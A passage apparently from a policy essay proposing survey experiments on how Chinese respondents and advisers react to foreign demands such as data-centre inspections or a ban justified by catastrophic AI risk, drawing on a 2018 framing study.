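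Getting permission might be harder than recruiting participants. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights partly because researchers could not ask about more sensitive rights, and questions about foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres may also be too sensitive. A smaller study of Chinese engineers, policy scholars and retired officials would be more informative about the people who advise the government. Each participant could judge several versions, so the study would need fewer people.

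Half of the respondents should also read an official Chinese reply that calls the ban containment. In the 2018 experiment, support for the women's post fell by another 8.2 points when respondents also read the standard party response, which said Washington was using human rights to threaten China's stability. If a similar reply erased any benefit from citing catastrophic risk, the coalition would need to persuade the officials who write such replies before trying to persuade their readers.
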